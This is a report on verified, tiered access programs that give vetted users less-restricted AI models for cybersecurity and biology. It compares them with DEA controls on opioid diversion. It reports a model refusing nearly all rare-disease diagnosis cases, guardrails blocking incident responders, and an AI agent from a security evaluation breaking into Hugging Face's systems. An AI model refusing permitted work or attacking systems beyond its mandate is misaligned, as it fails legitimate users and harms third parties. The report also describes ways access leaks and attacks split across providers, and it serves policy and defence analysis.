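# Can identity-verified tiered access keep dangerous AI capabilities with legitimate users?

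## Background: refusals, identity checks and diversion

In a verified access program, an AI developer checks who a customer is and what they do, then gives them a version of its model that declines fewer requests than the public one. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading US developers, run such programs for cybersecurity, and similar programs exist for biology. They exist because knowledge in both fields is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both protection and attack. For example, defenders trying to repair software look for the same flaws as criminals trying to break in.

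Keeping the permissive version with its intended users is difficult. The United States has faced a similar problem since the 1970s with controlled substances, the legal category that covers opioids and many sedatives and stimulants. Doctors, pharmacies and companies that handle these drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Large amounts have still reached unauthorized users, often through people and firms with valid registrations.

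### How a public model declines a request

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and place safety classifiers around it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these classifiers as smaller AI systems that run during a conversation and block the answer when the request or the output looks harmful. For Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model in mid-2026, Anthropic planned to send blocked requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

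In cybersecurity, nearly all refusals now come from classifiers. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) gave security tasks to seven closed models, which customers can reach only through a company's service, and recorded 5,614 refusals. Provider-side filters and fallbacks accounted for 99.5% of them. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 863 of 865 refusals came before the model had done any work. This reliance on filters matters for access programs because a developer can switch a filter off for one customer without retraining anything.

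A classifier will block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones, and the developer chooses which error to prefer. Anthropic deliberately set its classifier to block some requests that were probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also makes jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past the safeguards, less effective, because a jailbreak that shifts the boundary slightly will usually unblock only the harmless requests near it.

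### Why the text of a request is not enough

In a later post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. High-risk dual use includes writing exploits (code that uses a software flaw to break into a system) and penetration testing (attacking a client's systems, with the client's permission, to find weaknesses). A penetration tester and a criminal can make the same request, and the company writes that only context separates the legitimate case from the harmful one: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Fable 5 was to block such requests from both until Anthropic had better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

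Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. The question is ordinary in immunology, and it is also one step towards altering a virus so that it escapes immunity. Trained refusals and classifiers do consider context, but that context comes from what the user types, which can be false. An adversary can also split a plainly harmful project into a series of questions that each look mundane.

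*CyberDualEval* measures this problem with 430 tasks drawn from known software vulnerabilities and hacking competitions. Each task has three stages: explain the flaw, write a proof of concept that triggers it, and write a working exploit. Three security experts scored each proof of concept on a four-point scale for how much it would help an attacker. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they did so by refusing every proof of concept, including the 157 that the experts had judged safe. Overall, these models refused between 28% and 62% of safe requests. Any two experts gave a proof of concept the same score only about half the time, though they agreed on whether it was safe or risky in 82% of comparisons.

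Saebo and colleagues then added a sentence of context to a smaller set of tasks, for instance that the user was testing a client's systems. Three of the five models behaved almost the same. GPT-5.6 Terra became easier to misuse, as its refusal rate for risky requests fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%, depending on the wording. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request but helped with fewer safe ones than before. An unverified claim of profession therefore either makes a model more helpful to anyone who makes the claim, including people who intend harm, or doesn't help legitimate users.

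Cautious models can refuse medical questions that have no evident link to weapons. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, found that the model refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 1,115 of 1,122 rare-disease diagnosis cases. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost none. Rewording the diagnosis cases in neutral terms left 90.7% of the refusals in place, and no answer arrived from the weaker fallback model. At launch, Anthropic had said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The two findings are compatible because the average covers everyone who uses the model for any purpose, while the refusals are concentrated in the fields where specialists work.

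In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Saebo and colleagues trace the attack to internal OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions with commercial models, but the models' guardrails blocked the work because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. "You can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads", the chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026). His business depends on open models, so he has a commercial interest in promoting them, but the company's disclosure also says the episode is not an argument against safeguards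 on hosted models.

### From judging the request to judging the person

A lowered-refusal variant is a version of a model, or a setting of its safeguards, that answers sensitive requests the public version declines. OpenAI trained a separate version of GPT-5.4 that "lowers the refusal boundary for legitimate cybersecurity work" (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Anthropic instead removed some of the filters without changing the model. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

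If access to Mythos 5 leaked, unauthorized users would gain more dangerous capabilities than Fable 5 offers. In tests reported by Anthropic, Fable 5 with its classifiers on performed about as well at cyber tasks as the older Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 in skills such as exploit development. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups with chemical and biological work.

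Developers decide who receives such a variant using a know-your-customer (KYC) check, borrowed from banking, in which the supplier confirms who a customer is, and sometimes what the customer does, before providing the service. OpenAI reasons that risk depends on the user, the signals of trust around that user and the level of access, as well as on the model. Each level, or tier, has its own permitted uses and entry requirements.

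Wybitul argues that tiered access is a strict improvement for requests a model would otherwise refuse, because a legitimate user can either accept the refusal, as now, or go through verification and get the answer. He adds that safety need not suffer, because developers can make the checks strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. His argument depends on the checks deterring that many, which his paper, a conceptual proposal, does not test. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more cautious prediction that tiered access will improve the balance between usefulness and misuse but not eliminate the risk.

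The change also makes a mistaken approval more serious. A classifier error wrongly releases or withholds one answer, whereas a developer that approves the wrong person gives them access to everything in their tier for as long as the access lasts.

### Identity, profession and intent

A KYC check may try to establish three different things, and success with one says little about the others.

Identity is the easiest thing to check. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks individuals for a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. Wybitul says commercial identity checks cost under two dollars a user, and sees their main value in deterrence and the trail they leave for investigators. But the checks have gaps. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both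 models for everyone.

Proving a profession takes more evidence, such as a certificate in offensive security, public credit for finding a vulnerability, or, for a doctor, a state license. Requiring this evidence narrows the pool to people with a plausible need, but it also excludes some people who need access and lack such proof. Wybitul warns that requiring certificates that don't exist in every country would exclude legitimate researchers.

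No document proves intent, so developers ask for promises. Anthropic asks in-house red teams, who test their employer's systems by attacking them, to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each exercise in advance. OpenAI makes users responsible for staying within the approved scope. Even a sincere promise can lapse, since people may change jobs, fall into debt or come to resent an employer long after the check. Behavior doesn't always reveal intent either. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which relays a *New York Times* story from 2026, reports that Anthropic cut off several users whose activity looked close to weapons work, though it didn't know whether they meant harm.

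### Diversion, and why drugs are a useful comparison

Diversion occurs when a controlled good passes from an authorized channel to unauthorized people or uses. DEA's *Gastonia Pharmacist Sentenced to Prison for Illegal Distribution of Oxycodone* (2025) describes a simple case, in which a licensed North Carolina pharmacist stole oxycodone, an opioid, and alprazolam, a sedative, from his pharmacy's stock. He sold them without a prescription to a customer he knew was reselling them on the street, and he took a share of the proceeds and sometimes suggested the price. Investigators recovered at least 1,500 pills. He made more than $20,000 in a few months and was sentenced to two years in prison.

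His name and license were real, so a check of identity and profession would have passed him at any point in the scheme. The investigation began when someone reported the sales to the authorities. The pharmacy later paid $204,000 to settle allegations that it had failed to monitor him and to keep complete records of the drugs it received and dispensed.

Controlled substances resemble dual-use AI in that the same tablet can treat one person's pain and feed another's addiction, and nothing in the tablet shows which it will do. The system for controlling them is also large. The Department of Justice's *Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA)*, a budget summary for fiscal year 2027, counts over 2 million registrants, the people and firms on the DEA's register. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners*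 (2026) found fewer than 700 investigators responsible for more than 1.9 million medical practitioners, or over 2,700 practitioners each. Inquiries into practitioners generally start with a complaint or a tip. Because the system is half a century old, there are surveys, shipment data, court cases and enforcement files to consult. AI access programs are too new to have a comparable record.

The comparison is imperfect because pills run out and a missing bottle leaves a gap in the stock, while an AI model's answer can be copied without using it up or leaving a gap. But an AI developer can read every prompt and cut off an account within minutes, whereas a drug wholesaler has no such control over tablets it has already sold. The developer gives up part of this advantage under zero data retention, an arrangement in which it does not store a customer's prompts and answers.

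### Four routes of leakage

Access can reach the wrong hands by four routes, which exist for drugs and for AI models alike.

| Route | With controlled drugs | With AI access |
|---|---|---|
| False applicant | Someone registers with a borrowed license or an invented practice | Someone gains approval with a forged identity or a shell company |
| Dishonest insider | A pharmacist sells from stock | An employee of an approved security firm uses its account for real attacks |
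| Stolen or resold credential | A thief writes prescriptions under a doctor's registration number | A buyer uses another customer's login or API key, the code that lets software call a model |
| Honest user, output passed on | A relative takes a patient's leftover tablets | Exploit code from an approved tester reaches an outsider through a client or a shared file |

The entry check mainly addresses false applicants. An insider passes it honestly, a thief never takes it, and in the last case the approved user has done nothing dishonest. Other controls have to cover those routes, and Anthropic's program has some of them. Where the program allows API keys, it limits their life to seven days, which reduces how long a stolen key can be used. It lets approved firms give customers finished work that the firms' staff have reviewed, but it does not let those customers prompt the model or see its raw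 output.

Some diversion routes overlap. An employee who rents out a company login commits both insider leakage (diversion by someone with valid access) and credential resale (selling or renting out access, whether stolen or lawfully held). Counts by route can therefore add up to more than the total number of cases.

### Four questions that evidence can answer

The question of whether verified access keeps dangerous capabilities with legitimate users is too broad to settle as a whole, but evidence can help answer four narrower questions.

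Who gets access depends on how much a gatekeeper verifies and how much it takes on the applicant's word. DEA staff look up a doctor's state license, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that they accept a ticked box as proof that the doctor has taken a legally required course on addiction treatment.

The amount of leaked access is a poor measure of harm on its own, because a leak does harm only to the extent that outsiders could not get the same help elsewhere. In *CyberDualEval*, three open-weight models that almost never refuse completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check. A leaked variant no better than those models would add little, but one with a lead like Mythos 5's over Opus 4.8 would add much more.

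The harm from diversion depends partly on how soon someone notices it. The Gastonia pharmacist sold pills for a few months, while the agent that broke into Hugging Face spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Detection that is fast enough to limit the damage from stolen pills may therefore be useless against a software attack.

Whether the controls help or burden legitimate users depends on what those users could already access. A chance to verify helps people whom the public model refuses, but putting answers that were open to all behind a check burdens every honest user of those answers. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, but nearly all of that burden would fall on people who work or study in that field.

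## What AI access programs require before granting access

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the entry rules for their cybersecurity programs. Both require more of applicants as the permitted work gets more dangerous and reserve their highest tiers for organizations. The rules changed several times in 2026, while the restricted models became much better at attacking software.

### How OpenAI's program developed

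OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its strongest model for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presents the program as a way to spare honest security workers from restrictions meant for attackers. Individuals could pass an automated identity check to get fewer refusals. Teams that wanted a more permissive model could ask to join an invite-only group.

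On April 14 OpenAI began expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers. Customers in the highest tier could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, though OpenAI first offered it to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), individuals verified themselves online and enterprises applied through their OpenAI representative. The individual check used a photo of a government ID, which the identity-verification company Persona processed.

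OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels the program had by May 7. Everyone got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer classifier refusals, for work such as analyzing malware or checking that a fix works. A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for red teaming and penetration testing. OpenAI trained this preview mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

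Later versions were also more skilled. The full GPT-5.5-Cyber was released on June 22, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that the model turned known flaws into working exploits in 39.5% of the tasks on one benchmark, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, followed in November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) describes it as better than the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra at most cyber tasks. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those vulnerabilities were previously unknown.

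An outsider who gained access to the May preview would mainly have avoided refusals, whereas access to GPT-6 Cyber would also give them attack skills that the public model lacks. The same entry check now protects a more dangerous model.

### One task at three levels

OpenAI illustrated the May levels with two linked requests. In the first, a user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw in popular web software. Default GPT-5.5 blocks the request or offers harmless alternatives, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access writes the demonstration, along with a deliberately vulnerable server to run it against.

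In the second request, the user asks the model to try the exploit on a live system. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and suggests ways to check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for the attack and reports that it worked on a local test service. Nothing in the request shows that the user is authorized to attack the live system. The answers differ because of the access level, which OpenAI granted earlier to the whole account.

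In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two tiers to replace these levels, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for vulnerability research and attack testing. It also reported how often each model complied with requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. The public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, and Blue access raised that only to 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new model for Red customers, completed 95.0%. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose refusals had drawn complaints from security researchers, completed 57.3%.

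Blue access made so little difference because it removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's trained refusals in place. Saebo and colleagues attributed nearly all the refusals they recorded to filters, but when a filter blocks a request first, researchers can't see whether the model would have refused it too. OpenAI deliberately chose advanced requests, so its test provides little evidence about routine defensive work, where Blue is meant to help. Still, wrongly approving someone for Red gives them far more help with the most dangerous requests than wrongly approving them for Blue.

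### What OpenAI checks now

Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI says that a few hold Red access as an exception. OpenAI requires applicants to be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a stricter login setting that includes a hardware security key, a small device the user needs to sign in. The secret stored on the key must be impossible to copy, and the key must send signed information about its model so OpenAI can confirm that it qualifies. A login secret saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count. Users who remove the key or turn off the login setting can lose their approval and have to apply again.

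OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer process for organizations. The applicant fills in a form, and Persona then contacts the organization to verify the business. OpenAI separately checks eligibility and suitability before deciding whether to grant Blue access, Red access or both. Red customers must use single sign-on, which puts staff logins under the company's central control. GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval, and by default its API accepts requests only from network addresses on an agreed list.

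After approval, an administrator must still enable access for chosen users or projects. People who sign in to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, through ChatGPT must also turn on access before making a request. This reduces accidental use, but it lets the customer choose the users.

OpenAI bans customers from reselling Daybreak access or passing outsiders' requests through it. Security companies can serve clients through a separate partner program. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), approved partners may build the models into their products and services, but only the partners may access the models directly.

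### A biology model that depends on its entry check

OpenAI relies on admission even more heavily in biology. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a model for biological research and drug discovery that OpenAI trained "not to refuse sophisticated biology queries", with controlled access as the "primary safeguard". The model lacks the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on OpenAI's more widely available flagship models, though the company still looks for misuse afterwards. OpenAI did train the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, but this does not solve the problem of harmful requests that look like ordinary research.

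The company checks whether an applicant has a legitimate scientific mission, has a credible use for the model, properly oversees its research and can control who uses the model. Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening, while selected government bodies have their own route for work such as biodefense. An approved institution then decides which of its scientists get access. It must limit access to people with a legitimate need, guard against insider threats and remove users who no longer need the model.

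If access to GPT-Rosalind-5.5 leaked, the missing refusals would probably help a person with harmful aims more than the extra knowledge would. The model scored 53.3% on questions about mistakes in unpublished laboratory protocols, compared with 44.1% for GPT-5.5, but it did slightly worse on virology troubleshooting (51.2% compared with 53.7%). OpenAI had not trained it specifically on virology. Such a person would need to get past an institution's controls as well as OpenAI's, but OpenAI depends on the institution to run its own controls.

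### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lowers the cyber safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for approved users. The biology safeguards stay in place, and biologists have a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Mythos is the restricted counterpart of the public Fable. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, as were Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

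Until October 2026 the cyber program had a single level and did not include Mythos. Anthropic now divides it into three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, finding and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing and red teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attack testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
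| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Proof required | Identity or business check, description of the work | Business check, plus evidence of the team's or firm's security work | Business check, authority to test such systems, and an account of what Red Team Access does not allow |
| Number of users | No default limit for organizations; one for an individual | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
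| Login rules | Multi-factor login, which must resist phishing from December 15, 2026 | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and company-controlled devices | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and malware protection on devices |
| API keys | Replaced at least every seven days; no static or long-lived keys from December 15, 2026 | Seven-day replacement under the application rules, but switched off under the setup rules | Same conflict as for Red Team Access |
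| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |
| Serving clients | Separate approval for each staff-run service or limited product | Separate approval for each staff-run service | Separate approval for each staff-run service |

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Phishing-resistant versions use a proof that a fake website cannot capture and reuse. The December change brings Defense Access up to the login standard of the higher tiers and removes keys that a thief could keep using for days. It takes effect more than two months after Anthropic opened the tier with Mythos in it.

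Defense Access also reaches more people than its entry requirements might suggest. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval covers every user in the organization, whether or not they do security work. Larger customers on the Enterprise plan or the API can assign access by role or project. In the upper tiers, administrators can add people without a new application if they belong to the team named in the original one. If an API customer exceeds its limit, all its projects lose access until it is back within the limit.

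The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the type of applicant. An in-house team must document its employer's security program, name its leader and give its approximate size. It must also provide professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. An established testing firm needs only one item from a list that includes a recognized accreditation and recent public credit for finding a vulnerability.

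A smaller firm without such proof can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent client reference or similar document. This keeps the tier open to lesser-known firms, but a dishonest firm could also hold the documents Anthropic accepts.

Anthropic asks applicants for the upper tiers to attest to their security controls, including background checks on staff. An attestation is a formal statement by the applicant, not an inspection by Anthropic. Some other rules do not depend on the customer's word. Anthropic's software counts users and keeps a project inactive until the project's key settings meet the requirements.

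### Wide and narrow admission

The two companies started from different positions. OpenAI wanted clear, objective criteria and increasingly automated checks, and wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". There is a good practical argument for this. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects it studied, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in a year. Many of the people who most need to find flaws therefore have no corporate security team, and an invitation list of large companies would miss them.

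Anthropic began more narrowly, giving selected members of Project Glasswing access to capabilities that its public models might block. The Cyber Verification Program covered less capable models. When Anthropic reorganized the program, it moved Glasswing members to the top tier without reviewing them again for current models. It reviews new applicants for that tier in detail, in collaboration with the US government.

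Anthropic may also turn down an organization because of a risk that the capabilities could be diverted, or that someone could compel the organization to hand over access. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These judgments address real risks that a passport or business registration would not reveal, but they are harder for an applicant to predict or contest than a fixed list of required documents.

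By late 2026 the contrast had become less clear, and for individuals it had partly reversed. An independent researcher on a paid plan can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2, and expect an answer in about two days. The same researcher with Blue access from OpenAI gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some other models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, whose standard safeguards OpenAI lowers only for organizations with Red access. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals on GPT-6 Astra for Blue users.

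OpenAI's current criteria also leave more room for judgment than its April principles suggested. The company considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and it does not offer Daybreak in every region. Both companies now admit many users to a middle level and reserve the most permissive settings for organizations they have vetted more closely. Google has adopted the idea too, and Shao reports that its Fairwind Program gives vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails.

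### The case for checking identity, and its weak points

Wybitul argued that verification gives legitimate users a way past refusals and deters most adversaries. The published rules make the first claim more convincing. In OpenAI's August test, Red access changed the result for advanced requests from almost certain refusal to almost certain help. An honest user of the public model could not expect to achieve that by rewording a request. OpenAI also argues that defenders should get these capabilities first because other providers, including makers of open-weight models, will soon offer similar ones. If OpenAI is right, a program could be worthwhile even if its controls work for only a limited time.

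The second half of the argument is less certain, because people can share access after passing the check. OpenAI's hardware-key rule makes sharing harder because users can't copy the key. They can still lend it to someone, or sign in and type that person's questions themselves. Anthropic's user limits and OpenAI's approved network addresses make it harder for strangers to get in, but an employee working from an approved office and computer satisfies both requirements.

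An applicant might also pretend to be someone else. The ID, selfie and business checks make this harder, but the rules do not show how often a forgery succeeds. An easier method than forgery is for a person with a clean record to apply under their own name on behalf of someone who would fail the checks.

Oversight varies with who the customer is and how they access the model. A bank with a large security department can review what its testers do, but a two-person firm may have nobody independent to do so. OpenAI warned in April that it may see less about who is using its model and why when requests come through another company's platform. Anthropic restricts its program on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running AI models, because Bedrock does not yet support the human review the program normally requires.

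Intent is still the hardest thing to establish. Anthropic prohibits "any request with stated malicious intent" at every tier, but a careful criminal will not state their intent. OpenAI limits work to systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test. This rule gives OpenAI grounds to remove users who break it, but no way to identify them in advance.

Identity checks are still useful despite these weaknesses. A person who has given a real name and could lose valuable access has a reason to behave, and an opportunistic attacker may choose an easier tool. The checks are likely to work best against impatient outsiders and much less well against insiders.

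### What the rules leave unknown

A developer's practice can differ from its published rules. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It called the fault its own error and asked users to apply again. It did not disclose how many accounts were involved, what the fault was, or whether anyone who should have failed verification had gained access. Anthropic's contradictory instructions on API keys are a smaller example. A customer reading the application rules would expect to replace keys every week, but would learn during setup that the upper tiers do not allow API keys.

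Neither company's program documents give a rate of rejection, revocation or leakage. A low rejection rate could mean that few bad actors apply or that the checks miss them, and a high one could mean that the checks exclude many honest people. To interpret the rate, outsiders would need to know why applicants failed and how many succeeded on a second attempt, which Anthropic allows after seven days.

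Revocation counts would be just as hard to interpret without the reasons. OpenAI can withdraw an individual's approval over a missing hardware key, which is not misuse. Useful figures would count lapsed security settings, shared accounts and confirmed attacks separately, and would include the total number of approved users. They would still leave out any misuse that nobody noticed.

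## How drug registration works and what its AI counterparts are

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 created what US regulators call a closed system of distribution, in which a drug should pass only between DEA registrants until it reaches a patient. Patients do not register, and neither do employees who handle drugs for a registered employer. The act sorts drugs into five schedules. Oxycodone is in Schedule II, which has the strictest rules for any drug that doctors can prescribe, so almost every control in the system applies to it.

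### From the factory to the pharmacy

The first control is a production quota, which the DEA sets each year for every Schedule I and II substance and which is meant to cover medical use, research, exports and reserve stocks. The DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) allows 50,237,652 grams of oxycodone for sale, enough for more than five billion 10-milligram tablets. For oxycodone and four other opioids, the law also requires the agency to estimate diversion when it sets the quota. A quota limits the total amount of oxycodone that could be diverted, but it does not affect who gets it.

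Manufacturers, wholesalers, pharmacies and prescribing doctors all need DEA registrations. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that the number of registrants grows by about 3%, or 66,000, a year, which implies a total of roughly 2.2 million.

When a doctor first applies, a DEA specialist checks the address, Social Security number, state license and background, and must refer anything adverse to an investigator. The registration costs $888 and lasts three years. Renewal is much easier. In fiscal years 2022 to 2024, the DEA's software approved about 1.5 million renewals without further review by a specialist or investigator. The DEA objects to the auditors' term "auto-approved" because applicants must answer background questions and certify their answers. The auditors replied that it came from the DEA's own documents.

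The auditors also looked up 300 registered practitioners and found that 297 had active state licenses. Eight had arrests and probation on their licensing records. The rules required DEA staff to refer all eight for further review, but they had referred only two. When the DEA later examined the other six, it found no adverse action over their handling of controlled substances. The auditors did not draw a random sample, so these figures cannot give a national error rate.

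To buy oxycodone, a pharmacy sends the wholesaler a numbered DEA order form or its electronic equivalent. The wholesaler must make a good-faith inquiry to confirm that the buyer is registered (21 CFR 1301.74, reproduced by FindLaw). It must then report the sale to the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS), the DEA's database of drug transactions.

Manufacturers and distributors report to ARCOS, as do reverse distributors, which take back unwanted drugs. Each record includes the drug, quantity, date, order form number and registration numbers of both parties, according to DEA training slides (2025). Firms also report their year-end stock. These records let DEA staff follow oxycodone from firm to firm and look for discrepancies in the quantities.

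Firms may file these reports monthly or quarterly, and each report is due on the 15th of the month after the period ends. If a firm files quarterly, the DEA may not learn of a January 1 sale until April 15. The agency has asked firms to report monthly.

### Suspicious orders and missing stock

Part (b) of the same regulation also requires the wholesaler to run a system that detects suspicious orders, and to report any it finds to the DEA. Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern, but the regulation gives no numbers. According to DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A*, each supplier decides whether to set purchase thresholds and how high they should be.

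A pharmacy could avoid attention by splitting a large purchase among several wholesalers. The DEA's Retail Buyer Lookup Tool, which the industry requested, helps suppliers spot this. Before shipping an order, a supplier can enter the pharmacy's registration number and see how many suppliers the pharmacy has used and how much it has ordered from them in total over a rolling six-month period.

The SUPPORT Act of 2018 added a central database for reports of suspicious orders and required the government to share the information with states. Suppliers filed 840,230 reports in 2024 (Dorsey, 2025, *DEA Reporting Requirements, Reporting Tools, & Drug Trends*), but a report does not guarantee an investigation.

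If tablets disappear from a warehouse or pharmacy, the registrant must notify the DEA within one business day of discovering the theft or loss (DEA, 2024) and record the details on Form 106. Because the deadline runs from discovery, registrants report burglaries quickly, but an employee who hides a theft can delay the report indefinitely.

### From the prescription to the patient

Before a prescriber can sign electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs, federal rules (21 CFR Part 1311) require identity proofing, in which an approved identity service or the prescriber's own institution confirms who they are. The prescriber then signs using two of three factors: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a hardware token; and a physical feature, such as a fingerprint. A stolen registration number is therefore not enough to issue an electronic prescription, but these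 checks don't prevent a dishonest doctor from signing one.

After dispensing the tablets, the pharmacy reports the sale to a state prescription monitoring database. Doctors and pharmacists can search it to see whether a patient has recently obtained similar drugs elsewhere. This fills a gap in ARCOS, which tracks oxycodone to the pharmacy but not to the patient.

DEA analysts also use prescription data to look for signs of diversion. Dorsey found that patients paid cash for 31% of opioid prescriptions filled at least eight days early, compared with 16% of opioid prescriptions overall. Paying cash is weak evidence that any one patient is diverting drugs, because people who have lost their insurance also pay cash. The DEA acknowledged this possibility in its 2026 quota order but said few legitimate opioid prescriptions would meet its warning criteria.

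### Which controls have AI counterparts

AI access programs have counterparts to many of these controls, but mostly within a single company. They have no equivalent of the databases that show a customer's dealings with several suppliers.

| Drug control | Closest AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Production quota | **None** | User limits restrict how many people have access, but nobody caps the total supply of sensitive answers |
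| DEA registration | Approval for a verified access program | Each developer approves its own customers |
| Numbered order form | Login or API key attached to each request | Software identifies the account automatically |
| ARCOS transaction reports | A developer's own usage logs | **No shared database across suppliers** |
| Retail Buyer Lookup Tool | **None** | A developer cannot look up a customer's use of rival models |
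| Duty to detect and report suspicious orders | Safety classifiers and account monitoring | No central file of suspicious customers |
| Theft and loss reports (Form 106) | Contractual duty to report suspected unauthorized use | The report goes to the developer |
| Identity proofing and two-factor signing | ID check and hardware security key | The key protects the login, not each separate request |
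| State prescription monitoring database | **None** | No record follows one user across developers |

The counterpart to Form 106 is a requirement in the terms of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program that customers notify the company immediately if they know or reasonably suspect that someone has misused their credentials. As with Form 106, the deadline starts only when the customer notices something.

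OpenAI also relies on customers to report material changes to the information in their applications, and failing to do so is a breach of contract. The DEA similarly relies on registrants to be honest when they renew. In both systems, people whose circumstances have changed for the worse have the strongest reason not to report the change.

The login controls are a closer match. OpenAI's ID check corresponds to identity proofing, and its hardware key corresponds to two-factor signing. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes the ID check and the key as separate controls. But a doctor uses the second factor to sign prescriptions, while an AI user can send many requests after logging in, so someone who takes over an open session may not need the key.

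### The missing database across suppliers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs the nearest equivalent to a shared database. Its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Companies can warn each other about a new jailbreak or a suspected attacker. The agreement does not provide for a register of approved customers or a record of how much each customer uses.

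A researcher could ask one company's model to find a flaw in some software, a second company's to write the exploit and a third's to help hide the attack. Each company might see a plausible piece of security work. A warning about a known attacker would help only if one of them had already become suspicious. The drug system's lookup tool can help earlier, because it lets a supplier see unusual purchasing before anyone has accused the buyer.

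The AI exchange is narrow partly because the Frontier Model Forum had to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. The Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties, whereas drug suppliers are legally required to report. The Forum's *Progress Update* sets out plans to bring in other AI companies. Adding members would spread warnings further, but would not by itself reveal that one customer was using several models for parts of the same attack.

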